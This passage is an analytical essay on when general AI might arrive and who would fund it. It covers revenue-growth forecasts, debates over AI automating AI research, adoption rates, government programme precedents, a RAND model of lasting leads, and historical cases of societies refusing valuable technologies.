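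His main precedent was the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, reaching around $800 billion in 2000. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since then.

The next table shows how sensitive the date is to the slowdown if revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years until revenue has doubled seven times |
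|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 127 |

Erdil's median forecast was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, around 2045, and he gave a 30 per cent chance of it happening within ten. He wrote that the slowdown did not have to be exactly 30 per cent, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade forecast. The table does not support this, since a slowdown of 10 per cent per doubling adds only three years.

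Nvidia has since grown much faster than the straight line. Its quarterly data-centre revenue tripled from $35.6 billion at the start of 2025 to $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, doubling about every 13 months. Its annual revenue would reach $20 trillion in late 2032 if that pace held, or around 2042 if Erdil's slowdown began now. These dates assume automated work will sell for about what people now earn doing it. If it sold for a tenth of that and customers bought no more of it, the threshold would fall to $2 trillion, which Nvidia would reach by about 2030 even with the slowdown.

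Erdil checked his date by estimating how much computing the work would need. He expected AI at first to be no more efficient than the human brain at turning computing into useful work. AI is billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at jobs like online research, and he thought its advantage would shrink further on harder tasks. If present trends in price-performance continue for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about one two-thousandth of the brains' total.

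Erdil also calculated that AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading Nvidia chip, or its equivalent. This figure had stayed roughly constant since 2023 even though models had become much better, and he would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030. It has probably risen instead, since leading developers' revenue has been growing about 5-fold a year, roughly twice as fast as the computing power of AI chips sold. Customers are apparently paying for better AI and not just more of it, which makes the revenue loop stronger than he thought.

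### Through the economy or through the laboratory?

The feedback loop in Erdil's forecast involves the whole economy. AI automates many kinds of work, output grows, and people invest some of that output in more chips. Forecasters who expect AGI sooner usually expect a smaller loop, in which AI automates AI research and improves itself on the chips that developers already have. In that case, customers would need to support development for only a few more years.

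Erdil gave three reasons to doubt this smaller loop:

- A researcher's job is as messy as other office work, so AI is unlikely to automate it much earlier.
- Researchers need computing for experiments, and real-world data, as well as ideas.
- Many improvements in algorithms work only on very large models, so progress in algorithms could slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

He did not think these arguments were very strong. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for several months while the supply of computing no more than doubled.

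The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind on this question in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to improve so quickly that it matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

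Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where developers mostly want to know whether a method works. Many advances there come from persistence and from combining existing ideas. He describes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

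Patel's comparison is plausible for research that a developer can score automatically, but less so for deciding what to study, where models still do much worse than experienced researchers. The comparison does not depend on AI being good at ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models' poor ability to learn still limits their productivity, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all office work are wrong.

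Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts, which do not all concern the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | Median about 2045 |
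| Erdil, November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

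"Full automation" may include physical work. If it does, Erdil has shortened his forecast by more than the five years between his two medians. Most of the other thresholds are higher than AGI.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the smaller loop. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that much progress from a fixed supply of chips. But even on his view, full automation is likely within three decades. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a median of 2040 would imply a chance of about three in four by 2055.

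### Does slow adoption delay invention?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy only over decades. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital or bank that adopts a product has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and find out where the product fails. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it.

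They also warned against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they meant comparable to electricity and the internet, and that they did not expect AI's abilities to stop improving. That November they published an article with Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They still disagree, largely about whether anyone will build one in the next few years.

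Slow adoption would certainly delay the effects of general AI. It would delay the invention only if developers need something they cannot get without wide adoption.

Developers may eventually need the revenue from wide adoption, but not at first. A training run at Cotra's ceiling would cost about 0.6 per cent of what the world's workers earn in a year. Developers could collect that much from a few occupations, such as programming, while most of the economy hardly changed. The $10 trillion a year in Erdil's calculation is about 20 per cent of the world's labour income, which developers could not earn without very wide adoption. Slow adoption is therefore a much greater obstacle if general AI needs trillions of dollars a year than if it needs hundreds of billions.

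Evidence from 2026 shows that adoption is moving at very different speeds and has been fastest inside AI companies. Patel recounts OpenAI's report that use of coding agents by the top tenth of its researchers, ranked by usage, rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. These companies don't need a regulator's permission to use their own models, and their staff know where the models fail.

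Adoption has also been quick among other companies that write software. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast about the year 2040 said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles had not appeared. This is a fair description of the number of people and companies using AI, but a much less accurate one of how far they have reorganised their work around it. American output per hour has grown at an ordinary rate, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

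Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated over the same period. So far, slow adoption in hospitals, banks and government offices has not held back invention, because a few industries that adopted AI quickly supplied enough revenue and the laboratories could use the new models themselves.

This may change as developers turn to the work that AI still does badly. Much of what an experienced employee knows is not written down, and Erdil counts real-world data among the main bottlenecks. Developers can partly make up for the missing data by paying professionals to build practice tasks, such as closing a company's monthly accounts. It is harder to simulate a supplier who disputes an invoice, or a colleague who remembers why the firm stopped using a certain form. If AI has to learn such things on the job, companies that are slow to adopt it will also delay the development of general AI,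 and buying more chips would help little.

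## Would states and believers pay if customers did not?

If customers and lenders lost interest in AI, governments might keep paying for it for fear that a rival would build general AI first. Governments paid for most AI research before 2000, but the sums were tiny by today's standards. Some of the people who run or own AI companies might also keep paying, because they want to build general AI for reasons other than money.

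### How large could a government programme be?

The usual models for a state-funded project are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year (Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). The same share would now be about $130 billion, since American GDP was about $32.5 trillion a year in spring 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Quick Reference Tables*). *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 0.8 per cent, or about $260 billion today, because it counts everything NASA spent at the height of Apollo.

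Spending as a share of GDP shows how much of its income a country was willing to give up. Adjusting for inflation gives a much lower figure than scaling by GDP. Apollo's $3 billion in fiscal 1966 would be about $30 billion at today's consumer prices. Casey Dreier, who compiled the costs of the whole lunar effort for The Planetary Society, puts the total at $326 billion after inflation, but $717 billion when scaled to the same share of GDP.

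The table compares a government programme with several measures of private spending.

| Private spending | Amount | Share that $130 billion could replace | Share that $260 billion could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine large cloud companies, worldwide, 2026 | $957 billion | 14% | 27% |
| Five American technology companies, January to September 2026 | 2.3% of US GDP | 17% | 35% |
| AI data centres and equipment in the US, early 2026 | 0.8% of US GDP | 50% | 100% |
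| Goldman Sachs forecast of AI spending, end of 2027 | $1.4 trillion a year | 9% | 19% |

The second row comes from Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), the third from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and the last from *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's figure is much lower partly because it excludes assets unrelated to AI and dates from early in a year when spending rose quickly.

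On most of these measures, even a programme as large as Apollo could replace only a small part of the boom. It could do much more for research, because leading developers use only part of the world's AI computing (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*). A $130 billion programme would cover Anthropic's present spending on computing, about $40 billion a year, more than three times over. But at its recent growth rate, that spending would pass $130 billion in about ten months. The government could keep a few laboratories at their present size but could not pay for their present growth for long.

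Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that $244 billion a year in government money for three years could buy a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. They assumed political support and no war over Taiwan. The amount was close to what they expected American companies to spend on Nvidia's hardware. Those companies have since spent so much more that the government's money would now add less.

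The government could also bring existing chips together. Berg and Ho think that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, and would probably speed up the growth of training runs by about a year. Their project needs 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, which would cost about $5 billion a year at $75 per megawatt-hour. Bringing chips together would be easiest after a crash, when many might stand idle, and new chips would be cheaper then too. Parts are scarce now, and some suppliers want payment in advance, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦科技：九大 CSP 明年資本支出合計突破1.5兆美元 優於預期* (2026). A government that placed orders now would push prices up further.

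### Why would a government pay without a return?

Policymakers supported the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, and Apollo because they feared Soviet control of space. The government was also the customer for both, so nobody had to find a buyer.

Fear of a rival can justify a government's spending on general AI even if the programme earns no revenue. Suppose American officials believe that the United States would lose the equivalent of one year's GDP if a rival built general AI first. A programme that costs 0.4 per cent of GDP is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by 0.4 percentage points. Officials in the rival country can reason in the same way, and each government's programme gives the other more to fear.

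Fear can also keep a project funded through failures that would deter lenders. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding, although they knew almost nothing about it.

But this kind of support seldom lasts. The Manhattan Project ran for five fiscal years and Apollo for 14, and funding for both fell as quickly as it had risen. Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* calls this the classic pattern, in which costs decline as work moves from development to operations. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* reports that federal spending on all research and development peaked at 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 and later fell to 0.61 per cent.

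The Congressional Research Service also examined a less successful programme, the energy research that followed the oil crisis of 1973, which may be a better guide to AI. Everyone could see when an astronaut had reached the Moon, but energy officials had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private companies had to want the results. People also disagree about what counts as general AI, and its main customers are private companies. Energy research took only 0.1 per cent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $32 billion today, and most of its programmes shrank steadily during the 1980s, when oil prices fell.

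A government that thought its survival was at stake could spend far more. The United States spent over 40 per cent of GDP on defence in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The same share of US GDP today would be about $13 trillion. No government has treated AI as that kind of emergency.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

Fear of coming second makes most sense if whoever builds general AI first will stay ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another study for RAND, models when this would happen. One of two competing blocs starts with a lead of 3 to 24 months in AGI. If both have plenty of hardware, the gaps between them change as follows:

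d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Here *x* is the gap in the quality of technology and *z* is the gap in how widely the blocs use AI, both on logarithmic scales. φ and ξ represent the leader's head start, which fades with time. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much use rises when technology improves. λ₁ and λ₂ are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, for instance because the follower copies the leader.

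Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. The gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year if β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow by about 10 per cent a year if both are 0.3, even though the follower is still copying. When both λs are negative, a lead grows if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. A lead also grows if λ₁ is positive, which represents AI that speeds up its own improvement. If hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by investing its extra income in more data centres.

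Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Such a gap emerged in about 42 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 60 per cent with a two-year head start. Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the runs that produced it.

We should not read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assume that AI improves itself strongly enough to widen the technology gap. The model also assumes that AGI can replace people in all work, that it is reliable, and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out alliances and most political responses.

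The results help explain why officials who already expect AGI might pay a great deal to avoid being even a few months late. But those officials could also try to slow the rival down. Sytsma tested a policy that restricted the leader's chips and research once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. Export controls are much cheaper than a second Apollo programme, but they do not bring general AI closer in the country that imposes them.

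### What has the American government paid for?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Earlier that year, Aschenbrenner had predicted that the national security state would take over AI development. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, accepts that AGI may be near and essential to military competition, but argues that the government need not take over its development. The government can instead buy what it needs from companies.

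In 2025 and 2026 the US government mostly helped companies build AI with their own money. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, calls it the "chief enabler" of American AI firms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promised less regulation and faster permits for data centres. In the same month the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even at their maximum value, the four contracts total less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in each year.

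Larger sums have gone to practical uses. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, most of it for drones and other vehicles. In an executive order in November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is meant to train AI on the government's scientific data and use it to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials.

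Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's title does not imply a commitment to general AI. Its commitments are voluntary, and six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures might make AI companies more trustworthy but would not fund research if investors withdrew.

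A programme on the scale of Apollo would need money from Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. They might still fund one if China appeared to be pulling ahead, but probably not just to rescue AI companies.

### What does China's government want?

China's government has put more public money directly into AI. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that the state would provide up to 400 billion yuan, or about $56 billion, of the country's AI investment that year. That would be roughly 0.3 per cent of China's GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy. In March 2025 the government also announced a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other fields, which it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years.

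China's stated aims are mostly practical. A 2017 national plan calls for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the penetration rate of AI agents and smart devices of above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should concentrate on applications.

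China's Politburo called for attention to general AI in April 2023, but the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Chinese companies have been clearer. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described a similar aim.

In both countries, then, governments mainly want practical uses of AI, while some companies want AGI. Government interest in these uses can still support general AI, because the same models can help with factories, hospitals and weapons. But a government that wants results in factories has less reason to keep paying for larger models once the current ones are good enough. Rivalry between the two countries does not change this much if officials think AI helps an army mainly by strengthening the economy, as electricity did.

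### What does the state demand in return?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may want control of AI as much as it wants better AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

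Anthropic went to court, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

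The Pentagon was thus prepared to lose Anthropic, one of the best AI developers, to keep its freedom of action. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry with China will make the American government support AGI unconditionally, although the government could still buy from Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about what the company now takes in every 26 hours. A laboratory that depended on the government after a commercial collapse would have much less choice. The armed forces might want it to work on secure, reliable systems for particular missions and to stop research that did not serve those missions. Military funding for AI narrowed in this way in the 1970s and 1980s.

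### Do the owners care about profit?

Several people who control money for AI say they want more than a financial return. Altman told students at Stanford in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills on the way to AGI. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, said that year that he thought he was born to realise artificial superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. According to the investor Gavin Baker, Google's co-founder Larry Page has said he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race.

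The AI Now Institute argues that such talk also has a commercial purpose. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres, whatever today's products earn. The institute thinks warnings that AI could be catastrophic have a similar effect, because they make the technology seem all-powerful. It also notes that OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

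The institute's claim that existing models are shallow looks much weaker after AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026, but its point about motives does not depend on that claim. People can also sincerely believe something that helps them raise money. Decisions that require people to give something up are better evidence of what they believe.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and from 2021 to 2025 he let its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lose about $77 billion. Shareholders complained, especially when Meta's shares collapsed in 2022, but they could not overrule him. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. These founders can put a mission before profit, and their advertising businesses give them the money to do it.

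Anthropic and OpenAI have control structures designed to protect their missions, but neither has an independent income. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic has the power to choose most of the company's board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owned about a quarter of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it would shrink just when the company needed help.

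Putting the mission first might also mean stopping. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to overrule commercial interests but could not use it without losing the company's staff. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence that a laboratory can put its principles first, though the revenue it gave up was small.

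### Who would keep paying after a collapse?

Much depends on why customers and investors left. If interest rates rose or cloud companies could not repay their debts, officials and founders might still believe that AGI was near, and could buy chips cheaply. If AI itself had stopped improving, they would probably lose faith too. States also fear a rival less when it is failing. A fall in technology shares would make most of the believers poorer at the same time.

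The estimates below assume that belief in AGI survives. They apply past shares of GDP or revenue to today's economy and companies.

| Who pays | Precedent | Possible yearly amount | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, from fear of a rival | Manhattan Project and Apollo | $130 billion to $260 billion at the peak | 5 to 14 years, with only a few near the peak |
| US government, for economic reasons | Energy research after 1973 | $32 billion at the peak | Decades, but at a much lower level after the first few years |
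| Founders of Alphabet and Meta | Reality Labs | About $60 billion | Five years or more, if advertising holds up |
| Donors | OpenAI's first years | Well under $1 billion | Indefinitely |

The founders' figure assumes that Alphabet and Meta would each accept losses of about a tenth of their 2025 revenue, as Meta did with Reality Labs that year. It is the most dependable of the larger sums, because a few people could decide to spend it without asking lenders or Congress. But it is only about 6 per cent of what the nine cloud companies are investing in 2026.

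None of these payers could make spending grow several-fold every year, so progress would come mainly from better chips and algorithms. In the earlier worked example, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute took up to ten years instead of 2.4 when spending stayed flat. Alphabet and Meta might wait that long if their founders stayed in charge. A government programme would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

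## Over a century, can a profitable technology be refused?

A slump in funding matters much less over a century, because investors, governments or rich founders have time to try again. If general AI is possible and no global disaster interrupts research, the main thing that could prevent it is a lasting decision not to build it. Technological determinists expect any such decision to fail, because they think technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order and at roughly fixed times, whatever people choose.

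### The argument that refusals never last

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join their company and speed things up. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, thinks the invitation is inconsistent with the argument, since nobody needs to recruit for an outcome that is certain. This criticism is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten or delay the outcome but not prevent it.

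Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues think language models fit this pattern. They estimate that enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

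These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if a whole society had refused it. Some inventions also came much later than they could have. Drago mentions a geared machine that the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

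Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had been separate from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, professional armies and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but people can push carts too.

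Competition could explain both the similarities and the exceptions. A society that declines a useful technology tends to become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, which may conquer it or frighten it into copying them. Scholars call this explanation military–economic adaptationism. On this view, a village or a company has considerable choice, but the world as a whole has very little, because societies that refuse useful technologies eventually change their minds or disappear. The Aztecs lost nothing to their rivals by doing without carts until the Spanish arrived, because none of their neighbours had carts either.

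This pressure builds slowly. Suppose one country lets AI agents replace workers and another allows only AI that assists them. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, growth averaged 5.8 per cent a year in the first case and 2.0 per cent in the second. If the two countries start equal and keep growing at those rates, the first country's economy will be 1.2 times as large as the second's after 5 years, 3 times after 30 and 39 times after 100. Voters might accept the gap after 5 years, but a country with an economy one thirty-ninth the size of its rival's would depend on that rival's goodwill.

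Some communities that refuse modern technology survive on the goodwill of others. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a fellow determinist, gives the example of the Amish, who still avoid much modern technology but live inside a rich country whose army protects them. The pressure to compete would also disappear if every country refused at the same time, since none would fall behind.

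### Two philosophers' versions

A more cautious form of determinism is the "Technological Completion Conjecture" in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Decisions about research funding can change which capabilities come first, but a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as the science around it advances, until even a tiny effort is enough.

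Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. Permanently refusing general AI would be an example of the second, so the conjecture assumes that refusals end and cannot be used to prove that they do. It also sets no date and would still be true if general AI took a thousand years. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability do not have to use it.

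Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does give a date. He defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and expects it within centuries unless something prevents it. One of his arguments has three steps:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will eventually be able to simulate that machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A simulation of this kind would be human-level AI.

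In 2010, Chalmers thought the chance of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more than half, but that its arrival within 30 years would be surprising. His 30-year judgement already looks too cautious.

Chalmers calls anything that stops people from using their ability to build AI a "defeater". Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, since people might not want to build AI or might actively prevent others from building it. He considers motivation the most likely obstacle, but doubts that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, for fear that another country would build it first.

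On this view, people will build AI if they can, want to and face no serious obstacle. The best evidence about whether they might not want to, or whether someone could stop them, comes from other valuable technologies.

### What have people turned down?

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that people did not pursue even though somebody seemed to have a large incentive to do so. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of these cases in 2023.

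| Technology | Value forgone | Who stopped or slowed it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with reflective particles | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | Since 1974, when the idea was first proposed |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | Safety regulators, after local protests | Almost no new reactors since 1978 |
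| Nuclear power in Germany | About $3 billion and 1,100 lives a year from closing half the plants | The government, after mass protests | Since 2011 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | About €1.8 billion a year | Voters, in two referendums | Since 1987 |
| Faster trials of COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more worldwide | Ethics boards | Two to six months in 2020 |

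The first case is the most striking because the technology would be cheap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus perhaps $100 billion in side effects such as weaker solar power. Even publishing papers on the subject was taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

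Opponents still prevented experiments. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to test the method outdoors, and neither test happened. Governments will not use the technology until experiments show that the risks are small, so blocking the experiments also blocks its use. But this refusal may be weakening. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), who oppose such methods, write that interest in them is growing as the climate gets worse.

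AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries that made different choices. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States never banned it, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while reactors were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan and shut the last one in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident and again in 2011, when 94 per cent of voters opposed it.

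Heninger's American figure includes $16 billion a year saved on electricity. This assumes that better rules would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it would replace coal for a fifth of the country's supply of 4 billion megawatt-hours. The rest of the figure comes from cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. But nuclear power would save hardly any money if it replaced natural gas, so the cost of the refusal depends heavily on what people use instead.

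The vaccine case is more a delay than a refusal. In a challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show within two months whether the vaccine works. Researchers have done such trials for dozens of diseases. About 38,000 people volunteered for one on COVID-19, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) blames the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. People criticise a board for approving a harmful trial but seldom praise it for approving a useful one.

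Estimates of how many deaths the delay caused are very uncertain. Heninger estimated that having vaccines two months earlier would have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 deaths in the United States using one method and 20,000 using another, though he calls the second figure an underestimate. Both estimates assume that preparations for a challenge trial, which usually take a year or more, could have been finished by July 2020.

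### Do these cases count against determinism?

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to refuse because countries can burn coal or gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

The reply works well for nuclear power, since Germany kept its electricity supply after closing its reactors. Nuclear weapons are more ambiguous evidence. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments have therefore limited the number and use of a decisive technology, but they did not prevent its invention, which is what refusing general AI would require.

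Barnett and colleagues give other examples of failed restrictions. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Both technologies had already been invented, so these examples show how hard it is to stop copying. Yet copying can sometimes be prevented for a long time, as when China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners paid enormous sums for silk.

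Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because no country has pursued it and nothing else does quite the same thing. They argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. This is plausible, since a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least 25 years for the clones to grow up. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar received in 25 years is worth 9 cents today. But this explanation weakens over a century, and it will not be enough if nobody has cloned a person by 2100.

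Drago objects that determinists can explain away any counterexample this way, because they infer whether a technology offered a decisive advantage from whether people adopted it. He also notices that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim during the essay. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, and later say this only of technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages.

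The narrower claim can be tested if we decide in advance what counts as an overwhelming advantage. The technology should bring benefits quickly, have no good substitute, and give most of its benefits to whoever decides to use it. Cooling the planet meets the first condition. It partly meets the second, because cutting emissions would also work but costs far more. It fails the third because, by AI Impacts' estimate, a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, or about 0.03 per cent of American GDP.

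AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that the benefits were spread over so many people. The benefits were worth up to trillions of dollars, but the temptation for any one decision-maker may have been closer to $10 billion. Pfizer or Moderna, for example, might have earned billions from an earlier vaccine, but most of the benefit would have gone to the people it kept from falling ill.

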